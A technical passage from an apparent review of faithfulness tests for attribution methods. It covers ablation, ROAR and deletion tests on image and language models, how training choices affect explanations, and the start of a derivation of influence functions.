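| Integrated gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

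RISE scores each pixel by running the network on many randomly masked copies of the image. The two single-patch tests rank the 19 methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation between the first and last columns, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.37. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks second from bottom in the first test and fifth in the last. This difference helps explain why it does well here, although *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* remarks that removal tests score such methods relatively low.

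Grad-CAM is the most consistent of these methods. It ranks at or near the top in all three tests and also did well under ROAR on CIFAR-10. Part of its advantage may come from how coarse the tests are, since Hesse and colleagues found that methods like it did slightly better with fewer, larger patches. SmoothGrad-Squared, which was clearly the best under ROAR on ImageNet, does poorly here when applied to integrated gradients. Plain SmoothGrad lowers the single-patch scores of every method it is added to, but Rong and colleagues ranked it first on CIFAR-10 with their less visible filler.

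Some of the disagreement comes from how much the altered image differs from the one that was explained. In the usual deletion test, the experimenter computes the scores once and keeps using them even after most of the picture is gone. Hesse and colleagues instead recomputed the scores after every step. The signed versions of integrated gradients and of the gradient multiplied by the input then performed best, although they had done worse than their absolute versions when the scores stayed fixed. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign of a score matters more for small changes to an image, and its size matters more for large ones. If so, a signed attribution that is a reasonable guide to removing one patch can still be a poor guide to removing half the picture.

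## Token attributions in language models

An experimenter can delete a word from a sentence without choosing a replacement, but deletion changes the sentence's length and often makes it ungrammatical. The alternatives are to replace the word with a mask token or another word, so the problem of choosing a replacement for a removed feature also arises with text.

### Recomputing the attribution after each removal

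Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text classifiers in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They replaced words with a mask token, which keeps the text the same length. They also recomputed the importance ranking after each retraining, which Hooker and colleagues had found too compute-intensive for their image networks.

In Recursive ROAR, the experimenter masks the top-ranked 10 per cent of words in every text, trains a new classifier, computes new attributions from it, masks the next 10 per cent, and repeats the process. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", the first round might mask "great", and the second might mask "liked" after a new classifier starts to use it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial problem with 16 features, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

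Madsen, Meade and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to attention, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. They used eight datasets and two networks, an older recurrent network with an attention layer and RoBERTa-base, a transformer with roughly 125 million weights. No method was consistently best, and whether a method beat random masking depended on both the network and the task. On long medical texts about diabetes, for example, the gradient beat random masking only when they recomputed the scores after each round of masking, which ordinary ROAR does not do. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and rarely did well enough to justify it.

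The recursion makes a good result harder to interpret, though. After the first round, the attributions describe retrained classifiers, so success shows that the method keeps finding words these classifiers can use, but not that the whole original ranking was right. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same recursion without retraining, on models fine-tuned with masked text. Most experiments on larger language models also skip the retraining, but they use models that haven't been prepared for missing words.

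### One sentence and two replacements

A four-word sentence shows how the choice of replacement can reverse the result of an ablation test. Suppose a model classifies "a truly great film" as positive, and an attribution ranks the words "great", "truly", "film", "a". A random order starts with "a" and "film". The experimenter removes the first word from each order and then the second, by deleting them or replacing them with other words. The table gives invented log-probabilities of the answer "positive".

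| Words removed | Text after deletion | Log-probability | Text after refilling | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a truly great film | −0.1 | a truly great film | −0.1 |
| "great" | a truly film | −0.5 | a truly fine film | −0.2 |
| "great", "truly" | a film | −0.7 | a rather fine film | −0.4 |
| "a" | truly great film | −0.1 | no truly great film | −1.5 |
| "a", "film" | truly great | −0.3 | no truly great actor | −1.3 |

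Comprehensiveness is the average drop, measured here in log-probability. With deletion, the attribution scores (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5, much higher than the random order's (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. With refilling, the attribution scores (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2 and the random order scores (1.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.3.

The replacement words caused the reversal. "Fine" restored most of what "great" had contributed, and "no" added a negation that was not in the original sentence. A different random order or set of replacement words could easily have given another result, so a serious test needs many of each.

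Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking any particular replacement. They define the score of a prompt word $p_\mu$ for a response $r$ as

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} \Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at position } \mu)\,\Pr(w \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

The bottom line of the formula averages the response's probability over every word $w$ that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely the model thinks that word is. In the example, suppose the only candidates are "great", "fine" and "dull", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the response "positive" has probability 0.90, 0.82 and 0.05 with each word in place. The average is about 0.71, so "great" scores log(0.90 / 0.71), or about 0.24. The definition is clean, but the exact sum covers the model's whole vocabulary, which usually has tens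 of thousands of entries. It also shares a drawback with every method that infers replacements from context, which is that a word scores close to zero if the rest of the prompt makes it almost certain.

### Fifty random selections

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared deletion with refilling on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The tasks were judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of whole reviews (IMDb), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). They tested attention and gradient attributions on 500 examples per task.

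They kept the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and deleted or refilled the rest, so this is a test of sufficiency. The refill words came from other texts in the same dataset, minus a list of words that would give the answer away. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the selected words $r$ survive, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score on an empty text, the result is

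$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

They then repeated the calculation for 50 random selections of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these that the attribution beats, and a useless attribution should win about half the time. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random selections that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

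In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model's score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one, a gap of 0.28. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 of that gap and beats 46 of 50 random selections. When the deleted words are refilled, the score is 0.61, which preserves 0.39 of the gap and beats 68 per cent of the random selections. Even the deletion result is fairly weak evidence for a single sentence, because four random selections did at least as well, giving p = 5/51, or nearly 0.1.

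With deletion, the attribution did worse than random selection in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of these used the gradient, which is half of all its combinations, and only four used attention. On some short reviews, the gradient gave the highest score to the opening "a" and ignored words like "gorgeous". In the four such cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient did worse than every random selection, whether they deleted the other words or refilled them.

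They count a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence. Switching from deletion to refilling moved attention across that threshold in five of 28 combinations. The largest change was for the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent while the gradient's stayed at about 83 per cent. Attention therefore scored higher than the gradient under deletion but lower under refilling. On whole film reviews, refilling raised attention's win rate for most models. For the same Llama model it rose from 71.3 to 91.8 per cent, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves something that hardly resembles text.

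Three of the five changes were 6 to 8 points and may be noise, since the published confidence intervals usually extend 3 to 5 points on either side of a win rate. The other two, 23 and 44 points, are too large to dismiss as noise. Masks had an even bigger effect in a small check on GPT-2, the oldest model in the set. Attention's win rate on SST-2 was about 60 per cent with deletion and 13 per cent with either of two kinds of mask. Unlike RoBERTa, GPT-2 wasn't trained on masked text, so a mask token can be a reasonable replacement for one language model and a bad one for another.

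The gradient's win rate on GPT-2 also depended on the wording of the e-SNLI prompt. It was 15, 24 and 69 per cent with three versions of the prompt. The model's accuracy was between 31 and 34 per cent with all three, about what guessing among three possible answers would give. An attribution can be faithful to a model that is guessing, but its failure on such a model is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

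Basu and Chakraborty also report significance tests on BERT, an older and smaller model. In 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, no example gave a statistically significant result. The test had little power, so this is weak evidence against the methods. They used 100 random selections for BERT, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. If they applied their correction for multiple tests to all 500 examples of a dataset together, that p-value would be significant only if at least 50 examples had it. The share of significant examples could then only be zero or at least 10 per cent. The three non-zero shares were 11, 33 and 57 per cent.

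### Raw scores mislead

A high deletion score proves little without a random control, for text as for images. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates in a related experiment that removed steps from a model's written reasoning instead of words from its input. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights answering common-sense questions, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 out of 1, but the win rate was 19 per cent.

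Comparing raw scores between models is even riskier, because some models are more easily disrupted than others. Suppose two models read "a truly great film" and we remove two words one after the other, which we can do in 12 different orders. In the first model, the average drop is between 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the order. In the second, it is between 0 and 0.5. An attribution scores 0.9 on the first model and 0.5 on the second. The raw scores favour the first, even though the attribution found the best possible order in the second. A normalised deletion score corrects for this by using the range of scores available for the same model and text:

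$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

This gives 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. A text of 20 words has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, too many to try them all, so in practice someone has to search for the extremes. The normalised score must still be compared with random orders. If most orders in the first model score close to 1.2, then 0.25 is worse than chance. Dividing by the difference between the model's scores on the full and empty text, as Basu and Chakraborty do, doesn't solve the problem, since two models can have the same scores on both and still react differently to losing a single word.

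The amount of text left after a removal can also distort comparisons between methods. In a "soft" sufficiency test, the experimenter keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so more text remains when a method gives high scores to everything. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this alone made random scores look good. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 80 words remained with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Sufficiency, where higher is better, was 0.132 for random scores and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

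Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. If the target is 0.6, then $\alpha = \tfrac12$ works, because the square roots, 0.8 and 0.4, average 0.6. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

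With this control, integrated gradients beat random scores for sufficiency on IMDb, both on Llama 3.1 8B and on the similarly sized Mistral 7B. Averaged over five tasks, all eight methods beat random on both models. The methods did much worse on comprehensiveness. On the short review sentences of SST-2, none of the seven existing methods beat random on either model, and Huang and Chan's own method did so on only one, by a tiny margin. But when the models had to continue a biography, attention beat random on both, as did Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out each word's internal representation in turn.

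Image attributions showed a similar split, doing better in keep and retrain than in ROAR. A review often expresses the same opinion several times, so keeping a few well-chosen words is enough to preserve the answer, while removing them leaves others that support it. Even in the sufficiency tests, though, Huang and Chan found that most methods did better than random only when about half the text or more was kept. They can't tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. The difference matters a lot to someone who reads only the three or four most highlighted words.

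### What exactly is being explained?

A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen argues that an analyst therefore has to settle five things before computing or testing an attribution: which number to explain, what to hold fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit.

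Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The preceding words "Le chien est" can deserve much of the credit for "noir" coming next, since they make an adjective likely. But if the question is which English word led to "noir", the answer should be "black". Someone who answers that question using the attribution to the preceding French words will wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy.

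The difference was large in experiments with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 short factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens got 29 per cent of it, the question got 25 per cent, and the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat got 36 per cent. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 between the two rankings. The correlation fell further, to 0.57, when the method explained the chosen token's log-probability instead of its raw score, although both are measures of the same prediction.

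When all earlier tokens were eligible, the attributions beat random orders for 91 per cent of generated tokens in the deletion test and 78 per cent in the matching insertion test, which restores tokens in order of their scores. Nguyen used five random orders and up to 12 token positions. These are good results for a post-hoc method on an ordinary language model, but random orders are easy to beat here. The token just before the one being predicted usually matters a lot, and damaging the chat formatting could disrupt the model's output whatever the question was. A ranking that put the formatting and the most recent tokens first might also have done well, and would have been a better control, much like the edge filter for images.

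The 91 per cent figure also doesn't measure whether the attributions found the right words in the question. For longer answers, Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that the usual method of tracing an answer to the prompt misses indirect influence. That method computes an attribution for each generated token, discards the credit given to other generated tokens, and adds up the credit given directly to the prompt. Suppose the final answer gets 80 per cent of its credit from an intermediate result and 20 per cent from prompt word A, while the intermediate result depends entirely on prompt word B. The usual method discards the 80 per cent and gives all the remaining credit to A. Walker and Ewetz instead multiply the shares along each path back to the prompt, so A gets 0.2 and B gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

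The reported average improvements were as high as 40 per cent in tests with several attribution methods and four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. So part of the apparent unfaithfulness on multi-step problems may come from how people combine the scores rather than the scores themselves. But the method has to ignore negative scores and assume that influence adds up linearly, and neither simplification holds for a real transformer.

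### Finding an answer is easier than explaining a judgement

The clearest successes for token attribution come from tasks in which the answer is written in the prompt. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested attributions on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the internal vectors of selected words with zeros. They measured the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked words were kept, and subtracted the probability when those words were zeroed. The table gives this difference, in points, over a range of cut-offs, and higher scores are better.

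| Method | Completing a fact | Answering from a paragraph | Sentiment of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

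DePass splits a model's internal activity into the contributions of separate words. Jantsch and colleagues developed the method in the last row. Integrated gradients beat random by 60 points when the model answered a question from a paragraph, but by fewer than 10 on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The plain gradient did worse than random on both. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering of methods on five other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

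The integrated gradients result is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that post-hoc explanations of large networks are unfaithful, because nobody trained these models to make attributions meaningful. But the paragraph task makes the methods look better than they are. The methods were used to explain the correct answer, which appears in the paragraph, so a simple text search could find the crucial words without using the model. The reviews are a harder test, and the results on them are much less impressive.

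There is less evidence for larger models. Huang and Chan repeated their controlled test on Llama 3.1 70B, which they compressed to fit on one graphics processor. All seven methods they tried still beat random scores on average for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, three gradient-based methods fell slightly below random, including integrated gradients, which got 0.366 compared with 0.377 for random scores. Attention beat random on both measures. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the most capable commercial models because they can't access the models' gradients and attention weights.

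## How training changes the result

Most of the experiments so far compare explanation methods on ordinarily trained networks. Adebayo's qualifier about "standard training regimes" suggests keeping the method fixed and changing the training instead. If the explanations then become more faithful, their earlier unfaithfulness was partly due to the model.

### Gradients of ordinary and robust networks

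Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran this experiment for the plain gradient. They tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. After ranking the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, they made one set of images with only the top fraction $k$ of pixels and another with only the bottom fraction, setting all other pixels to zero. They then retrained a network on each set, as in ROAR. Their measure is

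$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for recognising the object than those with the largest.

They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. In adversarial training, an algorithm changes each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network has to learn to classify the changed image:

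$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x_i + \delta, y_i; \theta)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change $\delta$. Networks trained this way are called robust. The training is meant to help them resist malicious changes to images, and any benefit to explanations is a side effect.

Shah and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They kept between 5 and 100 per cent of the pixels and averaged the results over five runs.

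For standard networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN at every fraction below 100 per cent, so the gradient passed the test there. On Fashion MNIST, it was mostly no better than a random ranking. For both standard ResNets, it was negative and clearly worse than random whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels remained. The robust networks had positive scores on SVHN and Fashion MNIST at every fraction below 100 per cent, and the robust ResNets also did reasonably well. With 10 per cent of the SVHN pixels kept, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard one. Raising $\epsilon$ increased the scores on all four datasets.

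Negative scores, which Cai and colleagues blamed for poor ROAR results, can't explain the ResNets' failure, because Shah and colleagues ignored the gradient's sign. Other objections to retraining still apply. For example, a new network can learn the class from the positions of the missing pixels. Clumping affects both ends of the ranking, so on its own it would give a DiffROAR of about zero, but it could exaggerate a real difference. Shah and colleagues got broadly similar results without retraining, though these were less consistent across architectures.

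### A digit and a decoy

To avoid relying on retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Blanking out the block of lines left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks weren't relying on it. When the original network is tested this way, the unfamiliar input can change its output even if it wasn't using the part removed. That isn't a problem here, because the output hardly changed.

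The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The plain gradient was therefore misleading about which block the standard networks needed, and this failure appears without training a second network.

Shah and colleagues' explanation is *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and not the lines. Standard training therefore doesn't always make gradients misleading, even on a task nearly identical to one where it does.

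They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the problem. Each example consists of $d$ blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a signal that gives the label, and all the blocks contain a little noise. The theorem shows that, for a network with one extremely wide hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier, the kind of solution that training reaches if it converges, whose gradient has the same size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that could contain the signal, but not which of them contains it in a given example.

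In the simplest case there are ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An example with the label +1 might be

$$x = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, \; 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

A network could classify these examples by the sign of $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. The gradient is correctly 1 for each of these five inputs, because changing any of them would change the output. But four of them are already zero, so removing them by setting them to zero does nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for every other input, which exactly matches the effects of removal.

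In this case, the standard network is easy to explain, and the problem is using a measure of sensitivity to answer a question about removal. The remedy might not work on BlockMNIST, because the lines in the decoy block have nonzero pixel values.

The same example shows why robust training helps. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues allowed the adversary to change each input by up to 0.35. Lowering all five relevant inputs by that amount would reduce their sum by 1.75, more than enough to cancel a signal of 1, so a robust network can't just add up the inputs. It can succeed by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35, which makes the output flat around the empty positions and their gradients zero. The gradients of their robust network highlighted only the signal. Robust training had produced a different function, whose gradient better predicts the effect of removing an input.

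### Twelve ImageNet networks

Robust training can make a network much less accurate. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared standard and robust versions of five architectures on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 76.15 to 56.25 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 77.14 to 66.12 per cent for DenseNet-161.

They used 2,000 photographs to test nine attribution methods on these ten networks and on two more ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Two of their four measures test localisation, or whether a heatmap highlights the object inside a box drawn by people. On both, robust training significantly improved the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or to methods that look for important regions by covering parts of the image, such as LIME and RISE.

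Accurate localisation doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since the network may rely on the background. The other two measures were deletion and insertion tests on the original networks. Robust networks did better on deletion with every group of methods, but standard networks did better on insertion.

Nourelahi and colleagues traced this contradiction to how confident the networks were. The standard ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. A deletion test measures the area under the probability curve as pixels are removed, and a smaller area counts as better. If one network starts at 0.9 and another at 0.5, and both lose half of their remaining probability at each step, the second network's area will be smaller even though the explanations worked equally well. In an insertion test a larger area counts as better, so the more confident network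 has the advantage. Across the networks, the correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88.

We therefore can't tell from these tests whether robust training made the explanations more faithful. Nourelahi and colleagues left out ROAR because it required too much computation, so the main ablation evidence for robust training comes from Shah and colleagues' experiments on smaller datasets.

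A smaller improvement in localisation may be possible without losing accuracy. One of the two networks trained on mixed images reached 77.31 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50. Both mixed-image networks had localisation scores between those of the standard and robust versions.

### Retraining only the final layer

Far smaller changes in training can also affect explanations. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze all of a trained network except its final classification layer, which held less than 10 per cent of the weights. They trained that layer either with cross-entropy, the usual loss, which compares the classes with one another, or with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

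They measured localisation by arranging photographs of different classes in a grid and calculating the percentage of positive attribution for a class that fell on the photograph of that class. The table gives this percentage for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. Each row is a different way of training the frozen part of a ResNet-50. CLIP uses images paired with text, and the other methods use unlabelled images.

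| Training of the frozen part | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input improved consistently only on B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to be interpretable. For one vision transformer, the gain was 15.7 points with one attribution method but less than 1 point with two others. Its accuracy hardly changed (73.2 per cent with cross-entropy and 72.8 per cent with binary cross-entropy).

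Gairola and colleagues suggest that the cause is an ambiguity in cross-entropy. The network turns its raw class scores $s_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same number $\delta$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + \delta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + \delta}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Two final layers can make identical predictions from different raw scores. In one example, two such layers had localisation scores of 65.7 and 11.9 per cent.

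Suppose the frozen part of a network detects a long muzzle with strength 2 and a collar with strength 1, and the final layer classifies the image by scoring "wolf" and "dog". Layer B below is the same as layer A, except that it adds three times the collar signal to both scores.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" score | muzzle = 2 | muzzle + 3 × collar = 5 |
| "Dog" score | collar = 1 | 4 × collar = 4 |
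| Probability of "wolf" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Attribution of "wolf" score to muzzle, collar | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Probability of "wolf" without the collar | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For layer B, the attribution ranks the collar as the strongest evidence for "wolf", yet removing the collar makes "wolf" *more* likely. The raw "wolf" score does fall by 3, so the attribution would pass an ablation test on raw scores but fail one on probabilities. Attributing the difference between the "wolf" and "dog" scores instead gives the muzzle 2 and the collar −1 in both layers. This fix requires no retraining.

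Binary cross-entropy removes the ambiguity during training because raising the scores of the wrong classes increases the loss. It is also an ordinary loss for predictive accuracy, with nothing added to improve explanations. "Standard training" therefore includes choices that lead to very different explanations, and a claim about standard training in general needs evidence from more than one loss.

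Nearly all of this evidence measures localisation. The grid is fairer than a box around the object, because it counts background in the same photograph, such as snow behind a wolf, as correct. Still, the network sees the whole grid at once and may use evidence from another photograph, which the test counts as wrong. In the only ablation test, Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, and predictions were usually more stable for classifiers trained with binary cross-entropy. But this compares two different classifiers, and one might be less sensitive to missing pixels whatever the explanation. Comparing each explanation with random deletion on the same classifier would help to separate the quality of the explanation from the classifier's sensitivity.

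They also replaced the single final layer with three B-cos layers, whose design encourages their weights to line up with their inputs. On DINO, this raised the localisation score of integrated gradients from 70 to 89 per cent and accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1 per cent. Three conventional layers lowered localisation on the grid, so extra layers alone don't help.

### Teaching a language model about missing words

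A more direct approach is to train the model on the same kind of removal the ablation test will use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this for the text classifier RoBERTa. Such models are pretrained on masked text, but usually with only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens masked, while a deletion test may mask all of them. Fine-tuning on complete sentences can also make a model lose its ability to handle masked tokens.

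The paper's procedure, masked fine-tuning, leaves half the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, the experimenter draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. Explanations don't choose tokens at random, however, so texts masked according to an explanation might still be unlike those the model was trained on. To check for this, the experimenter compares the model's internal activity on these texts with its activity on randomly masked ones and calculates a p-value. A low p-value suggests a mismatch, but a high one can't rule it out.

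The experiments covered 16 datasets, two sizes of RoBERTa and nine attribution methods. Methods that work by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, and some gradient-based methods also improved. This fits the idea that removal-based explanations are less faithful when the model hasn't been trained to handle missing words. Such training may not help every method, since the scores of most attribution methods fell when Hesse and colleagues trained an image classifier with missing patches.

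Testing explanations on these models takes so little compute that a program can search directly for the order of masking that damages the prediction most. Unlike masking one word at a time, this search can reveal that two words substitute for each other. It will do well on a deletion test because it optimises the result of that test. Its results are useful for learning the effects of masking, but they don't show whether gradients or attention are faithful.

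### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, extends this approach to all of a language model's training. The model learns to fill in masked tokens when anywhere from almost none to almost all of the text is masked, so the mask becomes a familiar way to represent a missing token. Madsen and colleagues call this a "trained absence baseline" and use it as the starting point when they compute input attributions with integrated gradients.

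Training on masked inputs makes masking a fair test of the model, but it doesn't ensure that the attributions will pass. Integrated gradients also uses blends along the path from the mask to the real token. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along this path, but the training they describe uses only whole tokens and whole masks. Experiments are still needed to show whether the scores predict the effects of masking.

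The model also has a concept layer just before its output. This layer rewrites the internal activity $h$ as

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{k}$ combines concepts from a labelled library of more than 33,000, $\hat{u}$ combines concepts the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the raw score of an output token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

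$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $W_y$ contains the output weights for that token. If the concept "winter weather" contributes 0.8 to the score for "snow", deleting that contribution lowers the score by exactly 0.8. In an ordinary language model, deleting a concept found after training may not change the score by the amount attributed to that concept.

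The guarantee covers only edits made at the concept layer. When Madsen and colleagues steer the model's output, they also add a concept's direction in earlier layers, and those edits have effects on later layers that aren't simply additive. The softmax ambiguity also remains, because a concept that adds 0.8 to every token's score has no effect on the probabilities. An exact account can still be uninformative if most of the score comes from unlabelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, but they count labelled and unlabelled concepts together.

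Steerling-8B's developers report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The difference in computation makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from interpretability. In a more controlled comparison, they trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation and found a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how performance scales. This comparison leaves out any loss of performance from switching from next-word prediction to masked training. A fixed difference in exponents can also produce a slowly growing gap. If the loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$ without the layer and $C^{-0.048}$ with it, where $C$ is the amount of computation, a thousandfold increase in $C$ widens the ratio between the losses by about 1.4 per cent.

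These figures come from Adebayo and his colleagues at Guide Labs, which builds such models. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially if they compared the input attributions with random rankings and measured how well the scores predict the effects of masking.

### Does this explain the models in use?

A method that works only on specially trained models may not explain the models people already use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* acknowledges that its approach requires a specific model. An auditor who receives a finished model could fine-tune a copy and explain the copy, but the explanation might not apply to the original. In the ImageNet experiments, the robust ResNet-50 was almost 20 points less accurate than the standard one, so the two must have given different answers on at least 19 per cent of the images. Even two models that give the same answers can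 respond differently when part of the input is removed.

The objection is weaker for developers, who can change the training before they release a model, so that the model they explain is the one in use. "Specially trained" can also mean very different amounts of training, since retraining a final layer takes much less computation than pre-training a language model from scratch.

The objection is consistent with Adebayo's claim. If explanations work only after special training, then he is right about standard training, and his proposed solution comes too late for existing models. Stronger evidence against the claim comes from explanations that work without special training, such as the gradient on SVHN and several of the token attributions tested on ordinary language models. People who can't retrain a model can still choose a different explanation method. For image classifiers, Nourelahi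 and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, which localised objects about equally well on standard and robust networks.

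## Training-point rankings compared with retraining

The influence of a training example is the change in a prediction when an experimenter retrains the model without that example. In ROAR, retraining was a problem because it replaced the network being explained with a different one. Here retraining is the appropriate test, since a training-point ranking is supposed to predict what the retrained network would do. The experimenter also doesn't need to choose a replacement value when leaving out a whole photograph, as they would when removing pixels from one.

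Measuring the influence of every ImageNet photograph by retraining the model without it would take more than a million training runs, so researchers estimate it with influence functions. A ranking is faithful if the estimates match the results of this leave-one-out retraining.

### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the formula from the statistics of simple models to machine learning.

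1. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. Give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely.
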